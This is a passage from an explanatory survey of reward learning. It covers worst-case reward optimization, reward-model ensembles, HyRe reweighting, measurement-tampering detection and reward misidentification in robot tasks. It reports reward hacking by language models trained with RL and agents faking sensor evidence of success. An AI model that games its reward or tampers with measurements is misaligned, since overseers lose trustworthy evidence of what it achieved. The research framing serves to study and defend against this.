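The first term is the average return over the candidate rewards. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of them, such as the worst 10%. The developer chooses $\lambda$ based on how harmful a mistake would be, so a car might get a lower $\lambda$ than a vacuum cleaner. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions.

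In the CoinRun example with $\gamma=0.95$ and the original two rewards, an agent that plans only for the worst case takes the long detour, which guarantees a return of 0.017. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11, the agent goes straight for the coin. With $\gamma=0.99$, the detour scores higher on both terms, so $\lambda$ doesn't affect which of the two routes the agent chooses.

Doing nothing also has to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies an agent with no mentor that can either follow its existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting can have arbitrarily bad results. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region and abstains where it already has evidence of harm. Under certain assumptions, including that similar situations have similar rewards, its average loss relative to the best choices approaches zero over time. The assumption that abstaining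 earns zero is reasonable when an agent stands still at the start of a CoinRun level, but not when it stops in the middle of a highway.

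## Several reward heads in language models

Language models are a natural place to try several reward models at once because developers routinely train them on learned rewards. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

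Three studies of multiple reward models or heads tested different things. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether an ensemble of reward models remains reliable while a language model is optimized against it. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested whether a handful of labels is enough to choose among many heads. Daniels and colleagues tested whether ACE can produce a head that recognizes a good outcome when an agent may have faked the evidence for it.

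### Varying the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed

A language model first goes through *pretraining* on a large body of general text. *Fine-tuning* then adapts it to a particular task, such as predicting which answer people prefer. Each stage has its own random seed, and the members of an ensemble can differ in either one.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without factual errors. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

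The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They differed much more in *best-of-n* selection, where a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Given the same 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not.

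The scores of the chosen summaries also show how far reward models share errors. On average, a reward model scored the summaries it chose at 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored them at 2.35. Taking 2.35 as the baseline, the first model's excess was 0.53, and about half of it also appeared in models with the same pretraining seed. The true excess could be larger, because models with different pretraining seeds may also overrate these summaries.

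In the main comparison, the average score from five reward models determined which of 64 summaries was chosen. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one the language model produced without any selection. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in pretraining seed.

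The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the models it evaluated, so it might share their errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single reward models. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of varying the pretraining seed on Reddit summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on the assistant task.

Averaging is not the only option. An agent could also trust the lowest score, as a worst-case planner would, but this requires an extra step when the reward models learn from comparisons. The usual training method assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$ is

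$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters. One model might score two answers 1 and 0, while another scores them 101 and 100. They express the same preference, but the lowest score would always come from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Even so, taking the lowest score gave a win rate of 88.3% with different pretraining seeds, slightly worse than the average.

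### When the language model trains on the ensemble

Best-of-$n$ selection can exploit a reward model's errors only if one of the $n$ answers happens to trigger them. Reinforcement learning can change the language model until most of its answers trigger those errors. The score then rises without a matching improvement in the answers, which is called *reward hacking*.

The table shows this for the assistant task with the smallest reward models. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training discourages drift from the original language model, so a lower weight allows more optimization. The figures are scores from the larger reward model, which was not used in the training.

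| Penalty weight | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice between a single reward model and an ensemble hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the single reward model's score falls first and the score of the ensemble with different pretraining seeds falls last. According to the larger reward model's scores, this kind of ensemble failed only at the smallest size. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences can miss it.

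Some of the hacks were easy to see. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

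Training on individual reward models from the ensemble changed the answers in the same direction, so averaging the reward models could not prevent the change. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but training can push a language model far from that boundary, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

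### How much independence an ensemble has

Later work has measured how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of an average. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

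With uncorrelated errors, averaging five models cuts the variance to 20% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%.

Language model judges' errors are highly correlated in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. This makes the nine judges equivalent to about $9/(1+8\times0.39)\approx2.2$ independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The effective number was 2.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

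All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy that independent votes would achieve, even with access to the correct answers. The judges were prompted language models rather than reward models trained on comparisons, but they came from different companies, which should make them more varied than five copies of T5.

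In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze the case where a developer draws reward models independently from the same training process and trains the language model optimally on their mean. They prove that as the number of reward models increases, the result approaches that of training on the process's average reward model. The ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average is correct, but if it is biased, the language model ends up optimizing the bias. They offer this as an explanation of what Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but did not run new experiments with ensembles.

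Part of the shared bias comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. Two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences favored different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one versions of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and found that such differences were surprisingly durable.

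An ensemble built entirely on Gemma could therefore share a preference that its training data never contained. Mixing base models would at least make that preference show up as disagreement, but it does not remove every shared error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports a test with four evaluators from different model families, including the language model being trained. The reward was their average confidence that a solution was right. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but declined with further training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

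### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among reward models cannot reveal reward hacking that exploits an error all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

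This limits what a disagreement loss could do for language models. It might produce a head that, unlike those in an ordinary ensemble, does not favor long answers. But the developer would still need a label, or some other outside evidence, to know that this head was the right one.

Ensembles are still useful. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, written by a small language model that was usually wrong. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on separate problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so averaging missed most of the possible gain. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

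### A hundred heads and a few labels

Averaging also discards useful information when the heads represent different but legitimate preferences. One user may want short answers and another detailed ones, and the average suits neither. *Hypothesis Reweighting*, or HyRe, instead uses a few labeled comparisons to decide how much weight to give each head. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn worked on both HyRe and DivDis.

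HyRe puts 100 small heads on one shared network. On a network with 2 billion parameters, the heads add only 0.03% to the total. Each head's score is the sum of two parts:

$$f_k(z)=f_k^{\text{prior}}(z)+f_k^{\text{learned}}(z)$$

where $z$ is the shared network's representation of the prompt and answer. The first part is a *prior network*, whose random weights stay frozen. The second part learns to make the sum fit the training preferences, so it has to compensate for a different random function in each head. On unfamiliar answers the compensation can be imperfect, and the heads can then give different scores.

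HyRe has no explicit disagreement loss and relies instead on random differences between the heads. In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement losses often gave worse ensembles, because the pressure to differ could outweigh the training data and make the heads diverse but inaccurate. Daniels and colleagues addressed a similar problem by asking for disagreement on only a few examples.

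To adapt the heads to a user or task, someone labels a few pairs of answers. If head $k$ gets $L_k$ of them wrong, its weight becomes

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-L_j}}$$

where $K$ is the number of heads. The final score is the weighted average of the heads' scores. This is a form of Bayes' rule that starts with equal weights and uses the number of errors in place of the usual measure of how improbable the labels are.

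Each additional error divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. If 60 of the 100 heads get the first label right, their combined weight rises from 60% to 80%. After five labels, a head with no errors has 148 times the weight of a head that got all five wrong.

Counting errors limits how much one wrong label can change the heads' weights. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a head that confidently disagrees with a wrong label would lose almost all its weight. On one set of prompts that a model should refuse to answer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe counted errors, but only to 62.3% when it used cross-entropy.

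DivDis selects a single head, but HyRe works better when it keeps several. When HyRe's formula was changed to put nearly all the weight on the best head, average accuracy on a group of RewardBench tasks was 92.9% with either one label or 20. With the standard formula, it rose from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with 20. Combining the heads helps, probably because they are overlapping variations on a reward function rather than separate concepts like color and shape.

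### Results on RewardBench and 32 preference tasks

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which consists of 27 sets of answer pairs. Label counts are per set, so five labels means 135 in total. "Best weights" uses the test answers to find the best weighting, which a developer could not do.

| Reward model | Original (%) | Equal weights (%) | 1 label (%) | 5 labels (%) | 10 labels (%) | Best weights (%) |
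|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Lee and colleagues' claim that HyRe beats the best reward models of these sizes with one to five labels per set is generous for the middle row. With one label, the heads in that row were less accurate than the original reward model, and with five they were only 0.1 points ahead. On the row's difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.5% with five labels and was only 74.7% with ten.

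The last column is encouraging because it shows that the heads can be combined into a much better reward than their average. In the middle row, the best weights are 6.0 points better than equal weights, and ten labels were enough to gain 2.6 of those points.

The wider test covered 32 sets of preferences, including those of ten artificial users with different values and readers at five levels of education. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across these tasks, but the gains varied a good deal. HyRe raised accuracy from the original reward model's 52.2% to 57.7% on human judgments of harmlessness, but only from 68.0% to 68.4% on judgments of helpfulness.

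A reward model fine-tuned on harmlessness judgments was 73.3% accurate on harmlessness but only 32.1% accurate on helpfulness. The heads that HyRe had weighted for harmlessness were still 64.2% accurate on helpfulness. Reweighting changes the reward model less than fine-tuning does, which limits both how much accuracy it can gain on the target judgments and how much it can lose on others.

HyRe also helped to choose better text. On summaries that people had rated, the heads with equal weights had a win rate of 61.4%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Reweighting them using one label lowered the win rate to 60.0%, while using 16 labels raised it to 63.5%. But nobody trained a language model on the reweighted reward, so these results are evidence about choosing among heads, not about resisting reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues had warned that the family of methods HyRe's prior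 networks come from might also underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

### What reweighting cannot recover

HyRe can only reweight what its heads have learned, so if they all learn the same function, every weighting gives that function and the labels have no effect. The frozen random networks usually prevent this in practice, but Lee and colleagues have no general guarantee that they will.

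HyRe also cannot learn a target that no linear combination of the heads can express. It is further limited to weighted averages of the heads, because its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If every head scores answer A above answer B, so does every weighted average. For example, if a hundred heads all favored lists, their weighted average would still favor lists however many labels the developer supplied.

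Tests on other kinds of data suggest that this limit matters. Reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2% on tumor images from an unfamiliar hospital, but it made essentially no difference on four other datasets (online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs). Lee and colleagues suspect that the new data in those four differed in ways the heads did not capture. They expect HyRe to work best when people disagree about what they want.

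The test closest to a complete spurious correlation was small and artificial. Each training example had five coordinates, all positive in one class and all negative in the other, so any one of them predicted the label. In the new data, the signs varied independently, and a randomly chosen straight boundary determined the correct labels. HyRe did better than fine-tuning with few labels but worse with many. This shows that random differences between heads can be enough for HyRe to work in a simple setting, but not whether they would be enough when one feature is much easier to learn than the others.

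### Good measurements and good outcomes

In *measurement tampering*, an agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the measurements that are supposed to detect it. Suppose several sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault. An agent that loses the diamond could alter all the sensors to report it as safe. A reward model trained on sensor readings would then reward the agent for tampering.

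Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to this problem using an existing benchmark. The source data were trusted examples, in which the measurements were always accurate. "The measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" therefore had the same labels, a complete spurious correlation. The target data were harder examples in which an agent might have tampered with the measurements. They aimed to train one head for the measurements and another for the outcome.

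| Outcome | Measurements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Real success |
| Bad | Bad | Visible failure |
| Bad | Good | Tampering |
| Good | Bad | Never occurs in these data |

Disagreement between the two heads is useful only in the third row. The agent in the benchmark never tampers when the outcome is good, so good outcomes always come with good measurements. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained the heads to disagree in only one direction, so ACE selected only the untrusted examples that looked most like tampering.

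Training the opposite disagreement as well would force ACE to select examples for the fourth row, and all of them would be wrong. Leaving out that direction also identifies the outcome head, because it is the one that outputs "bad" when the two disagree, so nobody has to label an example to choose between them. In CoinRun, both directions of disagreement occur, so a person had to pick the right reward.

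The benchmark's strongest method, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses more information than ACE. Some tampering attempts are incomplete, so a few sensors remain accurate while others do not. The method trains a classifier to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples, then uses it to look for similar signs of tampering when all the measurements agree. ACE treats the untrusted examples as unlabeled and does not use their measurements in its loss, although every method in the benchmark is meant to build on a model that has learned to predict measurements.

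Daniels and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They averaged the results over eight random seeds.

Probing for evidence of tampering scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on *Diamond in a Vault* and 0.961 on *Generated Stories*. ACE came within 1% of it on the first dataset. On the second, ACE fell further behind but did substantially better than two simple baselines, a classifier trained only on trusted examples and a model that predicted whether all measurements would look good. DivDis also beat both baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on *Generated Stories*.

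The benchmark's original developers had reported lower scores for probing, 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that slightly different starting models explain the difference, and caution against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones.

ACE could be most useful against an agent that always tampers with every measurement, because the probing method would have no conflicting readings to learn from. The experiment did not include such an agent. The setup also favored ACE in one respect, because Daniels and colleagues had set its bound at 0.1, which matched the share of apparent successes in the untrusted data that were fake (about 10%).

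The results show that a head can learn to recognize outcomes in a fixed set of examples, including some designed to look better than they were. No agent trained on the outcome head's scores, so nobody tested whether one would find new kinds of tampering that the head missed. The untrusted examples were also harder than the trusted ones throughout. Daniels and colleagues note that this could lead the heads to disagree about difficult examples in general, even when the measurements were accurate.

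## What carries over from classifiers and what breaks in sequential tasks

Unlike an image classifier, a reward model guides an agent, whose actions determine which situations come next. The table compares the bird photographs from the classifier tests with frames from CoinRun.

| | Bird photographs | CoinRun frames |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Land bird or water bird | Reward or no reward |
| Intended feature and its rival | Bird and background | Coin and right-hand wall |
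| Source of unlabeled examples | A fixed collection | The agent's own exploration |
| Share of unlabeled examples on which the features disagree | About 50% | A few percent at most |
| Information needed for the right label | One image | Recent frames, and sometimes earlier events |
| Effect of an error | One wrong label | A reward the agent may collect many times |
| Final test | Accuracy on new images | What an agent does after training on the reward |

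### What carries over

Armstrong and colleagues could treat a rewarding moment in CoinRun as a labeled picture because the reward is always 0 or 1 and the event that earns it is visible on the screen. Many tasks lack one of these properties. For example, a robot's reward is often a number based on its distance from a target, not a label. The published losses for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all compare labels, so a developer would have to sort such a reward into categories or design a new loss.

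Disagreement on unlabeled data can also reveal a second feature in a game, as it did when ACE produced a coin reward. This is a single result, so it doesn't establish how often the approach works.

Choosing between heads carries over most easily from classifiers to sequential tasks. One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between a coin head and a wall head. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among eight heads takes at least three answers.

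### Rewards are rare

Every photograph in the bird dataset shows a bird, but most frames of a game show nothing that either head should reward. Suppose an agent records 2,500 frames in new levels, touching the coin in 10 of them and reaching the wall in 10 others. Each event then occurs in 0.4% of frames, so the coin and wall rewards differ on 0.8%.

DivDis separates heads by reducing their mutual information. For two heads that always agree, this is

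$$-0.004\log 0.004-0.996\log 0.996\approx 0.026\text{ nats}$$

With balanced labels it would be 0.69 nats, so the most that training can gain by separating the heads is about 27 times smaller here. The loss still favors the correct pair of heads. A correct coin head and a correct wall head would have a mutual information of only about 0.00002 nats, because two rare events that never coincide are almost independent.

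But many useless pairs of heads score just as well. A head that never predicts a reward in the new levels has no mutual information with any other head. DivDis includes a term that penalizes such heads, but here the penalty is only 0.004 nats, compared with 0.69 nats when labels are balanced.

That term also requires an estimate of how common rewards are, which usually comes from the source data. If a developer had balanced the labeled CoinRun frames so that half showed a reward, the term would penalize a correct head by 0.67 nats and push both heads toward rewarding half of all frames.

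Multiplying the weight on the disagreement term by 27 would restore its size, but the estimates would still be noisy because about 60% of 64-frame batches would contain neither event.

D-BAT has a different problem because *Agree to Disagree* penalizes agreement on every frame, while the correct heads agree on 99.2% of them. The loss is lowest if the second head predicts a reward wherever the first predicts none, so an agent could earn reward for standing in an empty corridor. The source labels prevent this in familiar levels, but the second head could still make these predictions in new levels by detecting when the coin is in an unusual place.

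An ACE bound of 0.1 is far too high for these frames. If ACE processed all 2,500 at once with that bound, it would select 125 frames for each disagreement group when only 10 belong there, so at least 92% of its selections would be wrong. The bound should be at most 0.008, which means a batch would need at least 250 frames for ACE to select one per group. Daniels and colleagues tested a way to estimate the bound from held-out loss, but only on images. Here, a held-out fifth of the frames would contain only about four informative ones.

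For labeled data, the usual remedies for rare classes are to repeat the rare examples or give them more weight. Researchers have tried both extensively in ordinary classification. Both are harder to apply to unlabeled frames, because nobody knows in advance which frames to repeat or weight more heavily.

An untested alternative is to apply the disagreement loss to whole episodes. If the agent touches the coin in 10 of 50 levels, that event occurs in 20% of episodes, and two identical heads would have a mutual information of 0.50 nats. The signal would be much stronger, but there would be only 50 examples, and an episode's total reward does not show which step earned it.

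Because frames that distinguish the coin head from the wall head are rare, it would take about 370 random labels to have a 95% chance of including one, compared with 14 in the earlier example with colored shapes. Choosing frames on which the heads disagree, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids most of this labeling if the heads have learned different features.

### Exploration determines the unlabeled data

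Neither reward function rewards the agent for seeing a coin in the distance. If the agent never gets near the coin in a level, that level provides no example of touching a coin away from the wall, however many frames it contributes. Consecutive frames from one level also vary little because they share the same scenery, so the heads may disagree more easily about whole levels than about events.

An agent that does well in training may have little reason to collect the missing examples. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows this on a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent started in one corner and had to reach a goal in a neighboring corner. In the test, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

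They compared two ways of exploring. One agent occasionally took a random action. The other chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried that action there, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Rarely tried actions get a larger bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route in training. Over 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while the other did worse and its results varied much more.

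Counting visits is impractical when almost every screen image is new. For such games, Jiang and colleagues trained several value heads on a shared network and had the agent explore where the heads disagreed. Each head predicts a range of possible returns, which helps to separate randomness in the game from what the agent could still learn. Their method was the first value-based one to perform strongly on both Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, and Crafter, another benchmark with generated levels.

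This remedy has worked for agents learning to play with the game's own reward, but using it to collect frames for training reward heads remains only a proposal. Ordinary ensembles share errors, so if every head had learned to reward reaching the wall, they might all assign no reward to a coin in the middle of the level. Their agreement would give the agent no reason to touch it. A bonus for unusual events would be a better starting point, and once the heads' predictions had diverged, the agent could look for more situations in which they disagreed.

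### Two reward functions can lead to the same behavior

Two heads can disagree on many frames even though agents trained on them would behave identically. The best-known cause is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analyze in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It adds a reward for moving between states:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state, and the *potential* $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and is zero for states that end the episode.

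Suppose the agent starts at A, can move to B, and from B can move to a coin that ends the level. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and let the potential be 0.5 at B and zero elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 |
| B to the coin | 1 | 0.50 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.50 |

The original reward is given only for reaching the coin, while the shaped reward is spread over both steps. Going from A to the coin is worth 0.9 under both rewards. Going from A to B and back is worth zero under both, because the later loss in the shaped reward cancels the earlier gain. The best policy is therefore the same.

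Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, and that other additions to the reward can change it unless one assumes more about the environment. For example, a bonus of 0.45 for each move from A to B, with no penalty for going back, would make moving back and forth forever worth 2.37, compared with 1.35 for taking the coin at once.

If two heads differed only by reward shaping, choosing between them would be pointless. One could reward the agent for reaching the wall, and the other could reward it in smaller amounts for progress toward the wall. They would disagree on many frames, but the agent would run to the wall whichever one a person picked.

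Heads should therefore differ in the behavior they reward. One way to check is to add up each head's discounted rewards over complete episodes. Shaping changes the total by the same amount for all episodes that start in the same state, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A coin head would rank an episode that ends at a coin above one that reaches the wall without it, and a wall head would rank them the other way around. The episodes must be recorded to the end, because the potential does not cancel out in a recording that stops after 50 steps. Training an agent on each head and watching the agents in new levels would test this more directly, but it takes more computing time. Neither check is part of DivDis, D-BAT or the published version of ACE.

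### How much the data can determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. A learner that sees the exact return of every complete episode still cannot detect shaping whose potential is zero at the start, or learn the reward for transitions that no policy can reach. Comparisons between complete episodes leave almost the same ambiguity. Under the paper's model of noisy human choices, comparisons between fragments, including single steps, leave only the rewards for impossible transitions undetermined.

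Frame labels in CoinRun resemble judgments about single steps, so they rule out shaping in familiar frames. But in the training levels the coin is at the wall, so the agent cannot touch one in the middle of the level. The training labels therefore don't determine the reward for touching a coin there, and two heads could still differ by shaping that appears only in new levels.

Changes in the environment's dynamics can add ambiguity. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and on the ground otherwise. An expert's choices depend only on the average reward for jumping, so they fit a reward of 1 for the ledge and 0 for the ground as well as they fit 0 for the ledge and 1 for the ground. If the jump always lands on the ledge in new levels, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on where an action leads, the expert's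 choices may place no limit on the learned reward wherever the dynamics have changed.

They propose combining data from several environments. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) test a version of this idea in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, so each comparison places a limit on the weights. If a person prefers success to failure in an original CoinRun level, then

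$$w_{\text{coin}}+w_{\text{wall}}\ge 0$$

because a successful agent reaches both at once. (Discounting is ignored here for simplicity.) Repeating this comparison adds nothing. In a level with the coin elsewhere, a preference for taking the coin over reaching the wall without it gives

$$w_{\text{coin}}\ge w_{\text{wall}}$$

Their method first chooses environments that limit the possible rewards in complementary ways, then chooses inexpensive feedback within them. With the same feedback budget, it led to less regret in unseen environments than spreading the feedback uniformly. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when the budget was five items, but comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited.

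*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments in which an expert should demonstrate a task. The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then estimates how much a demonstration in each one would add to what earlier demonstrations have revealed.

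For example, suppose the demonstrations so far provide 8 units of information about one part of the reward and 1 unit about another. If an environment offers 2 more units about each, the ratio of new to existing information is 0.25 for the first part and 2 for the second. The algorithm ranks environments by the larger ratio, so this one would score 2.

The error bound for the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

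Both 2026 methods have worked in tests, but they need someone to supply the relevant features beforehand, such as the coin and the wall. They also need feedback or demonstrations in environments that reveal the difference, whereas ACE needed only unlabeled frames and one choice.

Another tested option is to assume the true reward is simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favors rewards that seldom change over time and can be described by a small set of features. In one test, the method learned a reward in an open grid and used it in a grid with blocked squares. The resulting policy scored −1.252, a policy that used the true reward scored −1.250, and the old policy, carried over unchanged, scored −1.285. In a "sticky" grid, the scores were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.302, respectively.

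These results are encouraging for simple rewards, but a preference for simplicity could also select the wrong reward. In CoinRun, it might favor rewarding the agent for reaching the wall over rewarding it for reaching the coin, for the same reason ordinary training does.

### Training steers the agent toward errors

A head that has learned the right feature will still make some mistakes. If a classifier mislabels one photograph in a thousand, the error affects only that photograph, but an agent can return to the same mistake at every step.

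Suppose a coin head correctly outputs 1 when the agent touches the coin but also outputs 0.01 for each step the agent stands near it. An accuracy test would count 0.01 as a correct "no reward". But over 1,000 steps with $\gamma=0.999$, standing there yields a discounted return of about 6.3, while touching the coin yields at most about 1 and ends the level. An agent trained thoroughly on this head would wait beside the coin.

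Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied failures of this kind with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

They used the true reward of each task to generate 52,326 comparisons between recorded episodes, then trained a reward model on the comparisons and an agent on the reward model. The reward model's inputs contained all the information it needed. They also trained an agent directly on the true reward.

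| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the failing agents scored higher than the successful ones under the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing agent averaged 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing agents had found behavior that the reward models overrated, so poor training of the agents cannot explain the gap.

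In Reacher, the agent folded up the arm and spun it. Fast movement was slightly associated with high reward in the recorded episodes, and the reward model extended this trend to speeds far beyond the data. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in those episodes, but none of them included the spin.

Separating features is sometimes not enough, as the feeding task shows. Most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. The correct reward used the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth. Both rewards depend on the spoon's position, so removing irrelevant features did not help. Output heads trained to disagree could distinguish the two rewards only if the unlabeled data included states with the spoon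 behind the person's head, and an agent might not reach those states until it had begun to exploit the error.

Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, test accuracy stayed high but the agents did much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

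They tried penalizing the agent for leaving the situations covered by the reward model's training data. This made performance even worse, because the penalty came from another learned model, which the agent could also exploit. They suspect other versions of the penalty could work. They also recommend collecting feedback repeatedly as the agent learns, but explored this only in a preliminary way.

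Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested more selective feedback in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. If every recorded agent walks to the goal and stops, reaching the goal coincides with keeping the water still, but an agent could keep the water still by stopping anywhere.

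Their method estimates which recorded episode would be most informative to rank, then uses comparisons to find its place in an ordered list. The list also gives the order of many pairs that nobody compared directly. Twenty episodes with different ranks, for example, give 190 ordered pairs.

The method had the highest average return in five of the six tasks. In a task with lava, its return was 17.65 ± 1.97, compared with 8.70 ± 12.83 for ordinary preference learning. The two methods differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. Each result covers only five random seeds, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Another method, which chose informative pairs but did not build a list, did worse than ordinary preference learning in four tasks, so choosing informative pairs does not reliably help on its own.

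In CoinRun, a developer could add this kind of feedback after diversification by briefly training an agent on the chosen head, checking which situations earn it the most reward, correcting any errors, and repeating. The 2023 experiment did not include this loop. Its short training run of 100,000 steps may have limited how many errors the agent could find, and a longer run might have raised the score or made the errors more damaging.

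### Rewards that depend on earlier events

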